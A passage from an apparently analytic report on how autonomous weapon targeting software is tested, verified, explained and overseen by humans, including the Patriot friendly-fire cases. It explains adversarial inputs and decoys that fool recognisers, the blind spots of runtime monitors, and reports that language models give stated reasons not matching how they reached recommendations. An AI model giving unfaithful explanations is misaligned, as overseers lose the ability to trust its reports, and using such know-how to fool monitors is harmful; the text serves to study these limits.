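Testers also have to check what a score measures. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated public models on new, militarily relevant images. To make civilian training data usable, the researchers merged cars, buses, trucks and tanks into one class, "vehicle". This is a reasonable way to test whether a model notices vehicles, but a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell a bus from a tank.

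New vehicle types cause a different kind of error. A network trained to distinguish launchers from logging trucks will also produce a score for a fire engine with a ladder on its roof, although its training data contained no fire engines. The score may be high, and it does not indicate that the vehicle type was missing from the training data.

Decoys are even harder to test for, because an enemy designs them to match the target profile. The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet. An enemy can break that assumption, for example by capturing a weapon and trying inflatable launchers on it until one works. Testers can build their own decoys, and the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends having people play the enemy in tests, but it acknowledges that their assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. A munition that ignored all 300 of the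 testers' decoys might still attack the first enemy decoy it meets in the field. Patterns designed to fool one particular network, like the tape on the speed limit sign, pose a more extreme version of the same problem.

Decoys mainly waste ammunition, unless the enemy puts them near civilians. Disguising military vehicles as civilian ones may be more dangerous to civilians in the long run. If troop carriers start to look like delivery vans, engineers will be under pressure to lower the detection threshold or retrain the network until it detects them, and it will then flag more real delivery vans.

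### New software, old evidence

Retraining can adjust every number in the network, so a new version may respond differently to any image, including those the old version got right. In the experiment with artificial camouflage, the retrained detector did much better on vehicles under branches and nets, but its average score on vehicles in multi-spectral camouflage, a covering designed to hide them from several kinds of sensor, fell from 75.4 to 70.9. Stein and colleagues then fine-tuned the image-editing model on real examples of that camouflage and used more of its output in training. That score rose to 79.8, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles fell to 64.9.

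Retraining a network on the same data produces a different network. Stein and colleagues trained each detector three times from different random starting points, and for some combinations of method and camouflage the scores typically varied by 5 or 6 points. A record of 3,000 clean trials is therefore direct evidence only about the version tested, and indirect evidence about the next version, to the extent that the two are similar.

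When a system is updated, testers don't have to discard the earlier version's test results entirely. They can rerun the stored images on the new version in a few hours, though they can't repeat the field trials that quickly. They can also use Bayesian statistics to combine earlier evidence with new results, which reduces the number of new trials needed. But someone then has to decide how much the old results count, which depends on how alike the two versions are, and the tests were supposed to establish that. Developers can separate critical software from the rest so that a change to the map display doesn't require new weapons trials, but this doesn't help when they retrain the target recogniser.

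Testing before use would show the least about weapons that keep learning while in use. The autonomy guidebook describes test results for such systems as only a snapshot, and warns that the systems can lose almost everything they learned in their original training. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that there was no reliable method for testing them.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that the pace of changes makes it harder to generalise from particular tests. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, report that the US Navy has updated combat software during a deployment. As the Pentagon's director of operational testing, Schmidt had approved the 2024 testing manual.

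Battlefield technology changes much faster in Ukraine. New technologies there lasted about seven months in 2022 before they were replaced, and four to six weeks by early 2025, according to Open Forum's *Brains v brutality*. These figures cover equipment of all kinds, so they are only a rough guide to targeting software. But more than 70 AI and computer vision systems were in use on the Ukrainian front, and a source quoted by The Strategist said such systems need constant updates. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision models, which makes updates easier. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russian firms that continuously retrain their models and quickly adapt successful designs to new roles.

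Suppose a version of the software lasts five weeks and a test team can run 20 good trials a day. The team would need 15 days, almost half of that time, to support a claim of "below 1%". Supporting "below 0.1%" would take 150 days, which is longer than the version lasts.

The harm a faulty update can do depends on what the software controls. In the Ukrainian drones described in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, software locks on to a target and steers for the last few hundred metres. If an update breaks this function, the drone will probably miss. If the software also chose the target, a faulty update could send the drone to a civilian vehicle. The head of one Ukrainian developer told the BBC that he expects drones to find their own targets eventually.

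If developers leave a recogniser unchanged, the enemy can learn to fool it, and its long test record will no longer show how well it works in current conditions. Developers therefore have to choose between software that has been thoroughly tested and software updated to counter the enemy's current methods. In a war they will usually choose the updated software.

### Weapons that work together

Drones in a swarm share information and divide up tasks without a person directing each one. They rely largely on AI for this and for targeting, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian forces have flown over a hundred missions with software from the company Swarmer that lets a group of drones decide which one strikes first. Even if a hundred missions had passed without a failure, the 3/*n* rule would support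 only the claim that the failure rate is below 3% per mission, and the missions presumably differed in size, terrain and software version.

The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the size of the swarm. If each of 20 drones can be searching, tracking, attacking, returning or out of contact, the swarm has about 95 trillion possible states. If the drones are identical, a tester might care only about how many are in each condition, which reduces the number to 10,626. But the positions of the drones and the order in which messages arrive also matter.

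Testing each drone separately doesn't show how they behave as a group. Suppose a swarm attacks a vehicle only if two drones flag it, and each drone wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag the same civilian vehicle only 0.04% of the time. But drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure could be close to 2%, and only testing the drones together would reveal it.

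Engineers call it emergent behaviour when a group does something that nobody programmed into its members. A swarm might send every drone to the same truck because their messages arrived late, or keep passing a doubtful target around until one of them attacks it. According to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, joint tests are necessary but not sufficient to find all such effects. Boulanin and Verbruggen consider exhaustive testing impossible when autonomous systems interact with people or with each other, since nobody can foresee every combination of events that could cause a failure. A swarm may also meet an enemy swarm, which its makers cannot obtain for testing.

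### What testers can do about it

Many specialists want testing to continue for as long as a weapon is in service. Under the 2024 manual, programme managers must set criteria for new tests after the weapon enters service, and the secret set of test images is meant to grow over time. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommends repeated rounds of testing, with virtual copies of the weapon and regular input from its users. Repeated testing catches faults that the first tests missed, but it is expensive, and the people and equipment may not exist. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's operational testers found, in their annual report, that they lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI. The think tank CNAS (2025) suggests that some trials could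 be more efficient if test safety rules took account of uncrewed vehicles having nobody on board.

Field trials can make simulation more trustworthy. Testers first run large numbers of simulated missions to find the conditions in which the outcome is uncertain, since they learn little from cases where a drone is sure to succeed or fail. They repeat a few of these missions with the real drone. If the results disagree, they correct the simulation and run it again. But if the simulation matches fifty real flights and none of them was dusty, that is little evidence that it models dust correctly. Some decision software also works properly only at normal speed, so testers cannot speed up the simulation and can run far fewer missions.

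Monitoring in the field is meant to catch what testers could not foresee. A separate program on the drone can check for images unlike the training data and stop an attack when it finds them. Almansour and Tonguz compared three open-source tools for detecting such shifts in aerial images and found a trade-off between how well they detect a shift and how quickly they respond. Speed matters on a small drone with little computing power. Methods that compare a whole batch of images with the training data may detect a shift only after the drone has attacked.

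More fundamentally, a monitor of this kind detects unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers, so it would miss the 2% of civilian vehicles that the classifier on the road wrongly flags in familiar conditions. Errors are also harder to identify in combat than in testing. A test team knows which vehicles on its range are buses, but after a real strike, somebody has to inspect the site or find other evidence before the army can count the strike as an error. If nobody does, a weapon can build up a long record of apparent successes even if some of its strikes were errors.

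Narrowing the conditions of use avoids some of these difficulties because it reduces what the tests have to cover. If ten of the fifteen factors are fixed, for example by using the weapon only over open desert, in daylight and in summer, the 30 billion combinations shrink to 3,125. Boulanin and Verbruggen judged in 2017 that existing methods were workable only for systems that don't learn in use and operate in predictable conditions. It is still reasonable to trust test records most for such systems.

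The army must then accept that the weapon stays on the ground when the enemy moves at night, but soldiers are used to getting more out of their equipment than its designers intended. The autonomy guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb the American military built for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out how to do it with the same bomb. They could watch the vehicle and adjust their technique as they went. With an autonomous weapon, testers would have to repeat much of their work to find out whether the new use was safe.

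## Can the inside of a targeting system be checked by proof or explanation?

Trials only sample how a weapon behaves, so even 3,000 without an error leave some doubt about how it will handle the next picture. Engineers can also examine the software itself. They can sometimes prove mathematically that it behaves in a certain way for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tried. They can also use explanation methods to try to find out why it produced a particular output.

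### A proof for every input in a range

A common property to prove about a classifier is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input, within a distance *e*, if it assigns the same label to every input in which no value differs from the original by more than *e*. For a photograph, this means that making pixels brighter or darker cannot change the label if no pixel changes by more than *e*.

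Suppose a classifier has only two inputs, the brightness of two pixels. It computes

score = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.5

and outputs "target" if the score is positive. For the input (0.9, 0.1), the score is 0.3, so the label is "target". Now let each pixel change by up to 0.1. The score is lowest when *x*₁ falls to 0.8 and *x*₂ rises to 0.2, which gives 0.1. It is highest at (1.0, 0), which gives 0.5. Every input in this range therefore scores between 0.1 and 0.5, and that proves the label for all of them. If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, the input (0.7, 0.3) is also in range. Its score is −0.1, so local robustness fails. The limit is 0.15, where the lowest possible score reaches zero.

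The point (0.7, 0.3) is an adversarial input, which means the network misclassifies it even though it is only a slightly altered version of an input the network classifies correctly. The tape that made a Tesla read a 3 as an 8 turned a real road sign into an adversarial input. Attack programs search for adversarial inputs by repeatedly shifting the pixels in whatever direction lowers the score. Such a search can miss adversarial inputs that exist, whereas a proof rules out all of them within the range.

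Real networks contain the function max(0, ·) hundreds or millions of times. Each unit either passes on its value or outputs zero, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verification programs avoid checking them all by computing the lowest and highest possible values layer by layer, as in the two-pixel case. These bounds tend to become too wide. For example, if two units always output the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a program that treats them as independent will allow anything from −1 to 1. When the bounds are too wide to settle the question, the program splits it into cases, such as one in which a certain unit outputs zero and one in which it doesn't, and computes new bounds for each. It continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

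### From collision avoidance to images

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. To save memory, its designers had replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each network has 300 of the units described above, takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a fault could still lie between the simulated points.

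The team proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Another property took more than four and a half days of computing to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. The team also found a counterexample, an encounter in which one network's output was inconsistent with the original table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

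Verification programs are much faster now. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. The table gives some of the winning program's results.

| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
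|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table may well be bigger than the recogniser on a small drone, but some of the questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. The traffic sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, and two of the three had classified more than 95% of German test images correctly. The winning program found adversarial inputs for 36 of the 45 questions about them and proved robustness for none, so a good test score is no evidence of local robustness.

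Most of the changes were also tiny. In the questions about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, each pixel could change by 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The camera questions involved movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone in light wind moves much further between frames, and snow on a truck changes thousands of pixels by much more than one step.

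Targeting systems need detectors, which locate objects in a picture as well as name them. The competition included a simplified version of the well-known detector YOLO, with a much smaller network at its core. The winner proved 66 of 72 cases. A case counted as proved if at least one of the detector's boxes still named the right object after the change to the picture. A detector could meet this requirement even if it also drew a box around a tree and labeled it "launcher".

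Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. On one collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 labelled 84% of the test pictures correctly, and a verification program could prove local robustness for 66%. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. An army is unlikely to accept a recogniser that mislabels 43% of pictures just because its errors are stable.

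Verification programs can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, and the winner did so once. Vibecheck, which came second, made no such errors, although its developers had built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The tenth-place program reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, compared with the winner's 123. The designers of those questions had removed most images with known adversarial inputs, so the results can't show whether all 200 answers were right. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require programs to produce their proofs so that others can check them.

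Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer on a drone rounds its numbers, so a score very close to the threshold can end up on the other side of it. Engineers who compress a network to fit the drone have to verify the compressed version, because a proof about the original does not apply to it.

A decision-support system might use a language model to summarise intelligence. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods for verifying such models so far work only on small networks, but predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible.

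### No formula for a civilian

The main problem is that local robustness concerns whether a label is stable, not whether it is correct, and faster programs would not solve this. Suppose the munition's classifier labels a logging truck a "launcher" with a score of 0.91, and a verification program proves that the label survives every small change to the picture. The proof is sound, and it means the munition would attack the truck in all of those cases.

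To prove that a label is correct, engineers would need a formula for the correct label. Formal verification depends on what *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) calls "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". The ACAS Xu team could write such statements because the inputs were already distances, angles and speeds. Even so, one of the team's requirements was wrong. The proof method correctly found that 35 of the networks violated it, but the team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

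A camera supplies only pixels, so engineers who work on self-driving cars have tried for years to specify what a pedestrian is. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a rule based on legs, arms, a torso and a head, and points out that each of these is as hard to specify as the pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary's "a person going on foot", finds that an unambiguous definition is still an open problem, and concludes that engineers must treat the data set as part of the specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) also describes the training data as an implicit specification, but one that lacks mathematical precision. Using data as a specification is practical, but it weakens any check against that specification. If the labelled pictures define what a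 launcher is, and all the launchers in them stand in snow, a network that has learned to recognise snow meets the specification.

"Civilian" is even harder to define than "pedestrian" because it is a legal status rather than a shape. The ICRC's example of the bus that briefly carries soldiers shows that two identical pictures can require opposite labels. No classifier that receives only the picture can label both correctly, so there is no correct classifier to verify. A formula for "surrendering" would have to cover raised hands, a dropped rifle and a white cloth, and the law also protects an unconscious soldier, who can do none of these things.

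*VERIFAI* (2019), which presents tools for analysing AI-based systems, considers a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". It instead specifies what the whole system should do and checks this in simulation. The same approach could work for a weapon. "Never strike a civilian vehicle" is a precise requirement in a simulator, because the simulator records which vehicles are civilian. But the results apply only to the simulated world and share the known weaknesses of simulation.

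Proof is better suited to weapons with simple target profiles. If a naval gun selects objects by speed and heading, engineers could prove that it never fires at anything slower than, say, 150 metres per second. They would still have to assume that anything faster is a missile.

### Limits that engineers can prove

Much of the remaining software in an autonomous weapon is easier to verify than the recogniser. The drone that patrols the road with twelve bombs could have a release interlock, a short program between the recogniser and the bomb rack that blocks every release unless certain conditions hold:

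*d* ≤ *R* − *m*, *t* ≤ *T*, *n* < 12, and no abort command has arrived

Here *d* is the distance from the centre of the permitted area to the aim point, *R* is the radius of the area and *m* is a safety margin. The mission ends at time *T*, and *n* is the number of bombs already dropped. Suppose the area has a radius of 2,000 metres, the drone's estimate of the aim point is wrong by at most 50 metres, and a bomb lands at most 30 metres from where it is aimed. With a margin of 80 metres, no bomb can land outside the area. A program this short has so few possible paths that engineers can check them all.

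The proof doesn't depend on the recogniser, and would hold even if the recogniser labelled every object on the road as a target. This is a big advantage when software changes every few weeks, because developers can retrain the recogniser without repeating the proof, as long as the interlock is the only route to the bomb rack and an update cannot alter it.

However, the proof holds only if its assumptions about the physical world are true. If the enemy sends false satellite signals that shift the drone's estimated position by three kilometres, the interlock will permit strikes far outside the area. Jamming can block an abort command, so designers may prefer a weapon that stops attacking unless it regularly receives a signal to continue. The time limit is harder to defeat because the drone can carry its own clock.

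Besides the programs that detect unfamiliar images, engineers can add other run-time monitors. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a paper on a safety standard for cars, suggests some simple ones. For example, a monitor can discard any detected pedestrian who appears to be nine feet tall or more. Developers can also train two recognisers on different data and treat any disagreement between them as a possible error. A monitor on the munition could reject every object shorter than eight metres, which would protect most cars but not a logging truck as long as a launcher.

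Engineers can prove that the monitor's veto always blocks the release, but not that the monitor will veto every logging truck, since that would again require a formula for a logging truck. So for a weapon with a learned recogniser, they can limit the harm from its errors by proving that it will stay within a set number of strikes, a set area and a set period, but they cannot prove that any particular strike will hit a lawful target.

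### Heat maps

Engineers who cannot prove that a recogniser is right can still try to find out what its outputs depend on. A popular method is the heat map, or saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. The simplest kind measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In the two-pixel classifier at (0.9, 0.1), a small change to either pixel changes the score by the same amount, so the map highlights both. At (0.1, 0.9), the score is −0.5, and small changes have no effect because max(0, ·) outputs zero. The map is blank, even though the two pixels fully determine the result.

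A heat map can also look convincing and have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. In the first, researchers replace the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and see whether the map changes. In the second, they train a network on pictures with randomly assigned labels, from which it can learn nothing useful, and see whether its maps still highlight the features that matter for the real labels. If the map stays the same in either test, it can't be a good account of what the network learned.

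Some methods failed, and Adebayo and colleagues compared them to edge detection, which traces outlines in a picture without any training. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. Many produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that recognised digits no better than chance. An operator who sees the outline of a truck light up could easily conclude that the network recognised the truck, but the same outline might have appeared for a network full of random numbers.

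Some recent maps pass the first test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising a vision network designed to be interpretable greatly changed its maps. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the trained network's maps highlighted the hand, but they faded to a nearly uniform field when the researchers randomised the network's later layers. These maps were coarse grids of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell covered 16 by 16 pixels, which was too large to show the edges of individual fingers. A truck 20 pixels long in a drone's image would cover only a few such cells, so the map could not show whether the network relied on the load or the cab.

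Passing is also only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers therefore delete pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record how quickly the network's score falls. In a variant, they start from a blurred picture, restore the highest-ranked pixels first and record how quickly the score rises. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews the problems with such tests. In one benchmark, several heat map methods did little better than a random ranking. Results also depend on how much of the picture researchers remove at a time and what they replace it with. A network has probably never been trained on photographs with grey holes, so the holes themselves may lower its score, whatever they cover.

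Explanation maps are hard to check because, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains, people can mark where an object is in a picture but not which evidence the network used. If the network relied on the road surface to identify a truck, the correct map would highlight the road, but an operator would probably trust an incorrect map that highlighted the truck.

*PhaseWin* (2026) describes a newer method that searches directly for the image regions that raise the score. For one large vision model, it scored more than twice as high as an older method in the restoration test on misclassified pictures. But every method did worse when researchers used it to explain why the network had not chosen the correct label. After a strike on a bus, investigators would want to know why the network didn't choose "bus" as well as why it chose "troop carrier".

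### Examples, internal features and stated reasons

A program can show the training pictures that the network treats as most similar to the new one, instead of highlighting pixels. If it returns five pictures of launchers in snow for the picture of the logging truck, an engineer will suspect that the snow played a part. But the launchers and the truck may also both carry long cylindrical loads, and the examples don't show which similarity mattered.

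A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For the two-pixel classifier, (0.75, 0.25) is the nearest input to (0.9, 0.1) that the classifier does not label a target. Anyone can check this kind of explanation by running the altered input through the network. But in a photograph, the smallest change that flips the label is usually a faint speckle that means nothing to a person, and the result is an adversarial input. Engineers learn more from changes they can interpret, such as editing the snow out of the picture. If the score then drops from 0.91 to 0.40, the snow probably contributed to the original score, unless the editing program altered something else.

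Other researchers study the numbers inside the network. A single internal number often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites a long list of these numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers then name each entry by looking at which inputs activate it. If an entry for "missile tube" was active for the logging truck and an entry for "snow" was not, that would identify the fault.

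This only works if the dictionary entries correspond to what the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers would usually take as a good sign. Yet three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all the most frequent ones. In a targeting system, the rare features may matter most, such as white flags, which will appear in a recogniser's training data much less often than tanks.

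The team then used real language models to compare normal autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to those values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on how easily the entries can be interpreted, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on whether researchers can use the entries to edit what the model knows. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomised the language model instead, and found that autoencoders could get interpretability scores surprisingly close to those for a trained model. Image recognisers might give better results, but until someone shows this, a plausible name for an internal feature is weak evidence of why a weapon chose its target.

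A decision-support system built on a language model could also state a reason for each recommendation, for example that a vehicle carries tubes and is parked near a known launch site. The model generates this reason as it does any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the process that led to the recommendation. Researchers can test this by adding an irrelevant cue to some cases, such as a note that a senior officer suspects the vehicle. If the note changes the recommendations but never appears among the stated reasons, those reasons are at best incomplete. Language models have failed tests of this kind. Their stated reasons can still be useful because an analyst can check the facts they cite, such as whether there is a launch site nearby, but this does not show how the model reached its recommendation.

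### Who benefits from explanations

Researchers can test Wood's warning that explanations could make users less careful by showing two groups the same flagged vehicles, some wrongly flagged, and giving explanations to only one group. They have to count how many of the wrong flags each group accepts, because overall accuracy can be misleading.

Explanations can slightly improve operators' overall accuracy and still increase wrongful strikes. Suppose a system flags 100 targets, 80 of them correctly. Without explanations, operators accept 70 of the correct flags and 8 of the wrong ones, so they make 82 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 78 correct flags and 14 wrong ones, so they make 84 correct decisions, but wrongful strikes rise from 8 to 14. In some experiments on civilian tasks, explanations did make people accept more of a machine's answers, whether or not the answers were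 correct. Explanations are more likely to help if people can check them on the spot. For instance, an operator who sees a box around supposed missile tubes may notice that they are logs.

The case for explanation is stronger for developers, who have time to test what it suggests. The best military example comes from radar. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared recognition methods using MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks identify about 99% of its test images correctly. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the ground around it each contributed to this accuracy.

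Li and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Suppose a network's score for the correct vehicle type is 0 with nothing visible, 4 with only the vehicle, 3 with only the ground and 6 with both. The vehicle adds 4 if it is revealed first and 3 if it is revealed second, so its average contribution is 3.5. The ground adds 3 or 2, an average of 2.5, or about 42% of the total. Li and colleagues applied this method to three regions and eight networks. The ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the measured contributions, and its share was highest in the network with the best test accuracy.

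Li and colleagues also found part of the cause. The ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's differed between vehicle types in much the same way in the training and test images, so a network could use it as a clue to the type. When the team varied this ratio at random, the ground's share fell, although the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used a simpler method. He blacked out the vehicles and trained a network on what was left. It still identified the vehicle type in 73.3% of MSTAR images, when guessing would achieve 10%. On a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle, the figure was 63.3%, when guessing would achieve 2.5%. These results show that the background contains clues, but not that a network trained on complete images uses them. Shaya tested that on new scenes. A network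 trained on complete images identified only 22.8% of the vehicles, while one trained and tested on images of the vehicle alone identified 30.8%, so the background had made the first network less accurate.

The ordinary test score did not reveal this. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images scored 99.1% on complete MSTAR images, the same as Shaya's first network. With the vehicles blacked out, it scored 79.2%, which suggests that it was better at using the background.

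Heat maps in an earlier study, which Shaya cites, had also suggested that a network relied on the background for six of the ten MSTAR vehicle types. Heat maps can be unreliable, so this was only a reason for suspicion, but developers could test it by covering parts of the image and measuring the effect. A soldier with a few seconds to approve a strike can't do that. Finding the fault also didn't fix the recogniser, which still misidentified more than two thirds of the vehicles in new scenes with the background removed.

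## Does a human who approves each strike check the algorithm?

A recogniser that misidentifies most vehicles in new scenes might still be safe to use if a person checked each output before anyone fired. On the commander's road, the operator who approves or rejects each marked vehicle has an easier task than someone who checks the software itself, because she can look at an actual vehicle.

### What a reviewer needs

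To check the algorithm, the operator needs time and evidence that doesn't come from the software. If all she has is a box on a map and a score of 0.91, her approval adds nothing to the score. She must be able to tell a livestock truck from a troop carrier, and she needs the authority to refuse even when a superior is waiting for the strike. Her unit also needs a record of what she refused and whether she was right, to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

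Let *e* be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and *r* the share of correct recommendations that she rejects by mistake. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

If 10% of the recommendations are wrong and she never rejects a correct one, she has to catch 53% of the errors to reduce the share of wrong strikes among those she approves to 5%, and 91% to reduce it to 1%. If *c* equals *r*, the formula gives *e* again. A reviewer who rejects a random tenth of recommendations builds up a long record of refusals, but each strike she approves is as likely to be wrong as if she had approved them all.

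### The Patriot shootdowns

Some of the best documented failures of human approval involve Patriot, an American air defence system whose computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky. An operator must authorise Patriot to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

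The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired after querying the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, and getting no reply, most likely because its power supply had failed.

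The crew had little chance of catching the error. The missing transponder reply was also one of the signs the computer used to classify an object as hostile, so their check partly repeated the computer's. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without focusing on false alarms. The computer's criteria were also very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just the known threat from Iraq.

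*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew that shot down the jet had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Evidently, a person can follow the rules when approving a strike without checking much.

Commanders then tried to add a human check, which contributed to the second shootdown. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked on such systems for more than 35 years, much of that time for the US Army, describes the incident in *Patriot Wars*. Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire before someone had taken a second look. Later, electromagnetic interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only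 to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The officer had made a decision before the launch, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that his order would allow the system to fire automatically.

Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. With about 60 Patriot units operating, the system may have had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. It rarely did, but two of the eleven engagements Hawley counts were still against allied aircraft.

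The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that people can supervise an automated system reliably, because they are poor at staying alert for something that almost never happens. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

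Experts disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the operators. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military investigation of the F/A-18 case pointed to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley says that an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which he thought unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot shootdowns and other accidents to the way the military buys and develops software. These explanations are compatible. Hawley also criticises the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, which left operators few chances to influence an engagement. The designers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less other traffic to misidentify.

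Crews still shoot down their own side's aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg destroyed an F/A-18 from a nearby American carrier and narrowly missed another. Investigators blamed several mistakes in quick succession, hurried training and long-standing equipment faults, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### Experiments on wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often people accept a machine's mistakes by giving them wrong advice on purpose. Accidents don't show this rate, because nobody holds an inquiry when an operator rejects a mistake.

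*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how advice affected the way 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people most willing to follow it. But the percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not directly measure automation bias.

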